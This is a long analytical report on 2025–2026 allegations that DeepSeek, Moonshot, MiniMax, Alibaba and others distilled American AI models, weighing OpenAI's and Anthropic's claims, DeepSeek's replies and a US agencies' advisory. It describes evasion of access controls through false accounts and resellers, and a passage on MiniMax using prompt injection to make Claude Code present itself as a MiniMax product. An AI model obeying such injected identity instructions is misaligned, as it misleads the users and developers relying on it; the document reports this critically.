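OpenAI gave its fullest account in a letter to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. It said they reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", services that forward customers' requests and hide the sender from OpenAI. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain American models' outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways".

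According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers in the letter. OpenAI said that distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it, and attributed most of this activity to China and some to Russia. It also warned that copied models often lack the original's safeguards. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters or Bloomberg.

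### What the account records can prove

These allegations are much better evidence of intent than V3's confusion about its name. Opening accounts under aliases and hiding where requests come from are deliberate acts, and they leave customer records, which collecting text from the web does not. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models. She runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

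OpenAI has not published the records, however. Neither NDTV nor The News reports how many accounts or exchanges OpenAI found, which models they involved, or how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees. Anthropic published such counts later that month, and Toner calls its report the most detailed from an American company.

Some of the traffic could also have had a purpose other than distillation. In the supplement to the Nature paper, DeepSeek says it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to compare models' answers on two public benchmarks, as the rules of those benchmarks require. In OpenAI's logs, this automated grading might look much like grading for training. DeepSeek also mentions that o1's API was hard to access from mainland China, so a researcher there might have used a router only to run tests. This would still break OpenAI's access rules, but it wouldn't be distillation. OpenAI says the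 outputs were for distillation. It may well have good evidence, such as large numbers of requests that resemble training data, but it hasn't shown that evidence.

Conduct that OpenAI observed in 2025 also can't show how DeepSeek trained R1, which it released that January. OpenAI said in the letter that DeepSeek was using distillation to train its next generation of models. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The earlier claims about extracted reasoning bear more directly on R1, but the only public source for them is the committee's account of what OpenAI told it.

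According to FDD, some developers also claimed that DeepSeek had trained its mid-2025 update of R1 on outputs from Google's Gemini. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that DeepSeek's reputation for honesty rested partly on its claim that it had not distilled other models, and that this claim now seemed questionable.

### DeepSeek's answer in Nature

DeepSeek gave its most detailed reply in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. The referees had asked for more information about the training data. DeepSeek answered in the supplement that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.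 It said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the final phase of this training, when developers often use their best data.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

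According to the supplement, DeepSeek produced R1's first reasoning examples by giving several thousand problems to R1-Zero, the precursor it had trained by reinforcement learning alone, and keeping the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. V3 also tidied up the formatting and translated passages where R1-Zero had switched languages. V3 itself learned to reason partly from an R1 model. DeepSeek therefore did use distillation, but by its own account it distilled from its own models.

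In April 2026, Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, nevertheless told the House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He added in his written testimony that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used "external data" to improve R1. The reasoning examples in the supplement came from inside the company.

DeepSeek's denial covers only the base model's training text and R1's reasoning examples. It could be true even if the company had used ChatGPT to write ordinary chat answers for fine-tuning, or to grade its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes a statement by DeepSeek that it obtains some proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. A supplier could have used ChatGPT to produce its answers, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge, but there is no public evidence that one did.

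Outsiders can't check what R1 was trained on, because DeepSeek published the model's weights and method but not its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published on Springer Nature Communities, objects that this makes the R1 study opaque and hard to reproduce exactly.

### Why R1 did not need o1's traces

Others could still test whether the method works, which is the strongest point in DeepSeek's favour. R1's reinforcement learning needed only about 80,000 problems in maths, programming, science and logic with checkable answers, and no worked solutions. In maths, an attempt scored 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise.

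The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are identical and the problem has no effect on training. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which may be why it failed with DeepSeek's smaller models.

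DeepSeek's records of R1-Zero's training fit this account. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. A model first trained to imitate o1's traces would probably have used such words often from the beginning.

These are DeepSeek's own measurements, so replication by others is stronger evidence. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the American company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the recipe was probably good enough without them, based on other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work. Base models released since o1 may have learned from reasoning traces on the web, which would make the recipe look better than it is.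 But reinforcement learning also worked on a Qwen model that DeepSeek chose because it was older than o1.

Replication can show that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's traces to build a reasoning model, but it cannot show that DeepSeek never used any. It also provides little evidence about the rest of R1's training. DeepSeek took some of R1's examples for general tasks, such as writing, from the data it had used to fine-tune V3, and only DeepSeek can show who or what wrote the answers in those examples.

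## Anthropic's reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's letter to the House committee, Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so any use by these companies would have broken its access rules, whatever they did with the answers.

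| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for reinforcement learning; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; programming and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming by agents; using and coordinating tools |

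An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Claude was especially good at this, which Anthropic believes made it a target.

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, for less than 1%. DeepSeek sought more than advanced skills. It also had Claude write answers about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism that would get past Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

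Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. A company that only wanted to test a rival's model would also try a new version on the first day, but it would have little need for millions of exchanges.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

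The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, which open large numbers of accounts under false names and forward their customers' requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

A single request from such a campaign can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as a bank or shop might. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of this request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

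That pattern suggests someone is collecting training data but doesn't show who. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Details attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

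Anthropic has "high confidence" in all three attributions. The link to named employees is the strongest evidence, because it is hard to explain by chance. But that link ties a whole campaign to a company only if Anthropic grouped the accounts correctly, which is difficult when resellers mix their customers' traffic. A match with a product schedule would be weak evidence on its own.

### The letter about Alibaba

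On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters story, describes the letter. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June, and called the campaign the largest of its kind it had faced. According to Eastland's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*, the operators mainly wanted Claude's skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning.

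The blog Interconnected had argued that the three companies named in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude because they were independent labs that struggled to get good training data. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, so either that shortage is more widespread or it isn't the main reason for distilling Claude.

Some of the letter's claims go well beyond what account records can show. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic claimed that such campaigns turn American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". Anthropic also predicted that they would help Chinese companies sooner reach the level of Mythos Preview, a powerful model it had not released to the public. It later said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview itself.

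### The counts in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and reports much higher numbers than before. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total about every four hours.

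The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so they shouldn't be added. Even if the later figure includes all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter, it adds more than 120 million. Either the traffic grew sharply after the letter or Anthropic later recognised accounts it had missed. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

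According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude some of the requests customers had sent to their models, and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models, answered its users with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi over 20 days in March and April.

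Real users supply realistic tasks that a developer would otherwise have to invent, but their requests can also contain secrets. An employee of a Chinese technology company used what was supposedly DeepSeek's model to analyse internal documents, and DeepSeek passed the specifications and goals of the employer's main AI programme to Claude. Anthropic says the employer almost certainly didn't know.

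Developers could also get Claude's answers without sending requests themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that it was meant to collect training data. Text obtained in either way may not show up in the counts for the company that trains on it.

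### Exchanges per account

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The campaign in the Alibaba letter averaged about 1,150, or only about 26 a day over the 45 days the letter covers. Moonshot's relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts, each sending five or six a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. But at Alibaba's later peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 850 each.

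Even 850 isn't conclusive, because an agent sends a new request at every step and one programmer can run several agents. Averages also hide the difference between heavily used accounts and ones that Anthropic banned within hours. The case therefore depends much more on coordination between the accounts than on how busy each one was.

### What the exchanges add up to

Anthropic hasn't published token counts, so the table estimates them by assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, about 1,500 words for the request and reply together. It prices all tokens, including those in the requests, at $25 per million, about what Anthropic charged for output from its Claude Opus models in early 2026. The last column compares the estimated token counts with the 14.8 trillion tokens used in the first stage of training DeepSeek's V3, an example of how much text a large model learns from.

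| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost | Relative to V3's first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $7,500 | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $170,000 | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 26 billion | $650,000 | 0.18% |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 58 billion | $1.4 million | 0.39% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | $605,000 | 0.16% |
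| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | $1.2 million | 0.31% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | $7.6 million | 2.0% |

The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be much too low for agents, which often read long files before they write anything. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* That gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together in February, compared with 33 billion in the table. His assumption would make every token count above 5 to 12.5 times as high.

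The costs wouldn't rise as steeply. Much of a long agent exchange is input, which is cheaper than output, and an agent often resends the same files and earlier steps with each request. The companies may also not have paid list prices. Anthropic says that resellers often use stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, in which case the charges go to someone else.

Either way, these are small sums for companies of this size. According to Eastland, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars. A loss that large can't consist of API fees, so it must come mainly from lost customers.

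### Why a small share of the tokens can matter

Claude's answers can affect a model more than the last column of the table suggests, where even the MiniMax campaign looks trivial. A company would normally use them late in training, not scatter them among trillions of tokens of web text. The web contains an enormous amount of text about programming but very few complete records of an agent finding a fault in a large program, trying a repair that fails and then fixing it. A modest number of such records can change what the model does, and little training follows to dilute their effect.

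Fine-tuning datasets are therefore a better comparison. Lambert notes that the one for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens and that a set ten times as large would be quite reasonable. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected more than the whole Olmo 3 set. At that rate, DeepSeek's February total is 1.5% of the Olmo 3 set.

DeepSeek's total also looks small next to the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. The s1 paper reported a large improvement from only 1,000 examples, but the student model had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek already had R1, which could.

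Token counts are a poor measure of grading, because a long exchange may produce only a single score. If Claude had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade one attempt each, it would have graded enough attempts for about 293 steps of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's experiment with a Qwen model, which used 512 attempts per step. That experiment ran for more than 10,000 steps.

These totals don't measure how much text was used to train a student model. Developers filter heavily, as the s1 team did, and not every teacher's outputs help a student. In September Anthropic said its research had found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The s1 and R1 results make this plausible, but Anthropic published no figures from the research.

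### What was the traffic for?

Lambert made the best-known objection to the February report the day it came out. He thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and that a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing. In his view, Anthropic listed DeepSeek first because Americans had heard of it. He took the other two campaigns more seriously and thought data on their scale could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

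His point about DeepSeek was good in February, but it no longer holds if Anthropic's September count is right. A total of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks would be far too many for a minor experiment.

Tishler raised a harder problem, which is that the same requests can be used to validate a model as well as to train one. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, lists the difficulty of inferring training intent from API traffic among the topics of a discussion with Lambert and another researcher, Sebastian Raschka. Employees might also use Claude just to write software. In July, The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) reported that Alibaba would bar its staff from using Anthropic's programming tool at work. The ban suggests that some staff were using the tool, so some of Alibaba's traffic may well have been everyday programming.

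Anthropic's own findings partly support this. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems for model development and to research model designs. That may have helped Alibaba a great deal, but it isn't distillation, because it doesn't involve training a model on Claude's answers. Moonshot's relayed requests served paying customers as well as providing training data. Anthropic nevertheless describes its totals as the scale of "distillation attacks" and doesn't divide them by purpose, so the number of exchanges used for training could be considerably lower.

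Still, the September report contains much better evidence of purpose than the February one. In February, Anthropic inferred the purpose from the volume, repetition and subject matter of the requests. In September, it described how Alibaba extracted Claude's reasoning and converted it into fine-tuning data, and named three generations of Qwen models that had benefited. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows what happened to the text after it left Claude. One likely explanation is that the developers revealed it in their requests. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Those requests would have made the purpose plain, and evaluation or everyday programming can't explain them.

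In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) also objects to the phrase "distillation attacks", arguing that it lumps a standard training technique together with false identities, broken terms and tricks that make a model reveal hidden reasoning. Anthropic does separate the two, and in September it defined illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. But the phrase is repeated more widely than the definition, and Lambert thinks the confusion has already influenced proposals in Congress that could affect American companies building on Chinese models.

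### Evidence that only Anthropic holds

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome." But it published a summary, with totals, descriptions and one example prompt that approximates the real ones. Outsiders can't check how it grouped the accounts or whether it counted another customer's requests as Alibaba's. Such a miscount is a real risk, because Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second group were also forwarding requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold the records, which contain private data and would help distillers avoid detection.

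The accused companies have done little to challenge the details. Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg, didn't immediately reply to Reuters, and didn't reply to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He also noted, correctly, that distillation is common across the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge about false accounts. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too. In July, China's Commerce Ministry responded to a separate accusation against Moonshot by rejecting the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

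Anthropic has a stake in these accusations. It competes with all of these companies, and in February it used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported. By June private investors valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the accusations might help that sale by making Anthropic look strategically important, or hurt it by making investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubt to have the larger effect. If Anthropic only wanted to impress investors, it would have some reason to keep quiet about how easily rivals could collect its model's answers.

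Other organisations may be able to check part of Anthropic's account. Resellers sent requests through cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's API, and some targeted several American models at once, so other companies should have records of the same traffic. Anthropic says it has shared technical details with other AI developers, cloud providers and government authorities.

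## Kimi K3 and the joint advisory: the US government names companies

In July 2026 the US government began making detailed accusations of its own, starting with one about Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse, and they can see the requests that reach their models but not what customers do with the answers. US intelligence agencies might be able to find that out.

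Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but in blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to both for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

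Comparisons like these also made Alpaca and Vicuna look better than they were, and K3's result on a broader measure was less impressive. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reports a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The score put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

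### The accusation against Moonshot

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk (2026) recounts in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. A watermark, strictly, is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its model's text, and a model trained on that text can pick it up. Finding one would be strong evidence that a Chinese model was trained on an American model's outputs. But Bessent may have used the word loosely, for example to mean that some Chinese models output the name Claude when asked what they are, which is much weaker evidence.

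The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Kratsios gave no details of how the government had learned this. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry later rejected the accusation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

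Moonshot had described some of those innovations at the launch. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* names two changes to the model's architecture, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. The company says that these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. This claim doesn't rule out distillation, because the better data could include Claude's answers.

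Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia GB300 servers that it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Quartz (2026) describes these as restricted Blackwell-generation hardware. This is a separate allegation about export controls, and proving it wouldn't show that Moonshot had used Fable's answers. If anything, the extra computing power would be another explanation for K3's performance.

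### Nineteen days with Fable

The release dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Fable went offline worldwide because Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). It came back on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have used the public version of Fable for at most four days in June and 15 in July before K3's launch on 16 July.

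That is far too late for the first and largest stage of K3's training. Mowshowitz writes that K3's training cutoff, the date of the newest text used in that stage, is reportedly early 2026. Fable's answers could only have been used in the later stages, either as examples for fine-tuning or as grades for reinforcement learning.

Moonshot could have collected a useful amount of data in that time. Anthropic counted 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent exchanges only to Fable at that rate on those 19 days, it would have collected about 4.75 million. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 9.5 billion tokens, nearly half the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set.

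But Moonshot would also have had to filter the answers, train a huge model on them and test the result before 16 July, so anything it collected in the last few days before the launch probably came too late. Older Claude models, which had been on sale for months, would have been much easier to use. It's plausible that K3 learned something from Fable, but if it learned a lot from Claude, most of that probably came from Fable's predecessors.

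Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3's abilities but doesn't come close to fully explaining them. He cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's basic training was about eight months behind that of the leading models. Its later training was closer to theirs, which Mowshowitz attributes at least partly to distillation. This fits the general accusation against Moonshot, but doesn't show which Claude model Moonshot used.

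Users also looked for traces of Fable in what K3 could and couldn't do. One security tester found that K3 was good at programming in general but did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their hacking benchmarks. Fable refuses hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers might have this weakness. But the user who suggested this had seen the same weakness in other open-weight models and thought poor reasoning was a more likely cause. K3 showed no matching weakness in biology. Fable refused most requests in GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology, yet K3 did better on it than Opus and GPT-5.5, so K3 must have learned those skills from something other than Fable's answers to such questions.

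### What the agencies say about each company

The government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The NSA is the main US agency for intercepting foreign communications, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The three agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

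Two of the companies, StepFun and Z.AI, had featured little in the earlier accusations. StepFun is a developer based in Shanghai, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work, writing and agents |
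| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including GPT-4o and Fable 5 | Training K2 and K3; programming and maths |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude 4 models and GPT-5 | Programming, customer-service dialogue, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4's programming and agents |
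| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies give few quantities for individual companies. They attribute "billions of tokens" of GPT-5.5 data to Z.AI and "significant" Fable data to Moonshot. The claim about Moonshot repeats Kratsios's accusation without adding a number. Anthropic's own counts are much more precise, but they come from 2026, while much of what the agencies describe happened in 2025. The agencies' account also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

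The agencies say the companies reached American models through resellers known in China as transfer stations, cloud providers, and services that combine many models behind one API. They say the companies' software switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and that some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which costs less than paying for each token. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies single out StepFun for spreading its requests evenly over a pool of employee accounts.

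MiniMax also used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't explain why. MiniMax may have wanted answers written under its own name because a model trained on them wouldn't learn to call itself Claude.

The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse software for its own internal work, which isn't distillation.

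### Teachers that came after their students

The most serious problem is in the section on DeepSeek, where the agencies write that the company distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the American models existed. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the table compares each American model with the first version of V3 or R1 released after it.

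| Teacher named by the agencies | Released | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | Updated V3, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
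| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI model. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025, although "GPT-4 Mini" could be GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

The updates explain part of the list. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the May 2025 version of R1, and some developers suspected at the time that this version had been trained on Gemini's outputs. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before it, which is hardly enough time to use its outputs for training. R1 got no major update after May, so it can't have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, but later versions of V3 could have been.

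If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list, but the period can't have ended in mid-2025. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the agencies' dates are wrong for at least three of the 12 models, whichever versions of V3 and R1 they mean.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. An updated version of M2, called M2.1, followed in December, so the agencies seem to use one name for a whole series of models. This is careless but doesn't make the accusation false. StepFun's dates do fit. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, confirms that the newest model on StepFun's list, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025.

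The dates matter most for the original R1, because it started the political argument. The agencies mention R1's release in early 2025 and say the campaign produced training data for it. Of the teachers they name, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini existed by then, and none of them produces long reasoning traces. They don't list OpenAI's o1, which R1 was supposed to have copied. The advisory therefore adds no evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from o1.

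It does make a more modest accusation plausible, that DeepSeek trained its models' ordinary chat skills on GPT-4o's outputs. The skills the agencies list for DeepSeek include answering questions, creative writing and acting as an assistant, all of which it could have trained this way. DeepSeek's denial in Nature covered the base model's training text and R1's reasoning examples but not ordinary chat answers, so both accounts could be true. GPT-4 could also be on the agencies' list partly because DeepSeek has acknowledged using a version of it to grade benchmark answers.

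### The 5.6 million dollars again

The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line. The figure is incomplete, but adding the cost of that data would hardly have raised it. The figure is for the original V3, so only data collected before the end of 2024 counts. If DeepSeek had bought ten billion tokens by then at $25 per million, the price Anthropic later charged for Claude Opus, it would have paid $250,000, less than 5% of the $5.6 million. Salaries and failed experiments, which DeepSeek also left out, must have cost much more.

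The agencies may instead mean what OpenAI and others spent to develop the models that generated the answers. That would be a far larger sum, but no company includes its suppliers' research costs in its own training costs. SecureWorld points out that the agencies rely on DeepSeek's own figure and offer no independent estimate.

### An open-weight model on Moonshot's list

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on Moonshot's list. One of them is GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and doesn't prohibit training other models on its outputs. Moonshot could have downloaded GPT-oss-20b and run it on its own computers without using an account or a reseller, or breaching OpenAI's terms of use. Distilling it would be as legitimate as Nvidia's use of R1.

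Other entries are odd too. "Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is also on the list, so the agencies have counted one model twice. It generates images, so it is a strange source of training data for the skills they say Moonshot wanted, such as programming and maths. They also list GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, well before mid-2025.

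Apart from Fable 5, every model on Moonshot's list was available by October 2025. The list omits the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, although Moonshot would have had good reason to use them while developing K3. The latest model on DeepSeek's list is from September 2025. Both lists could come from information gathered in the autumn of 2025, with Fable 5 added to Moonshot's later.

The list may come from a menu of models in Moonshot's internal platform, though this is a guess, since the agencies don't give its source. That would explain most of these oddities, because software that gives staff access to many models through one connection lists every model they can choose, including open-weight models, image generators and duplicates under different names. If the guess is right, the list shows which models Moonshot's employees could use, but not which ones supplied training data.

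### How the agencies could know

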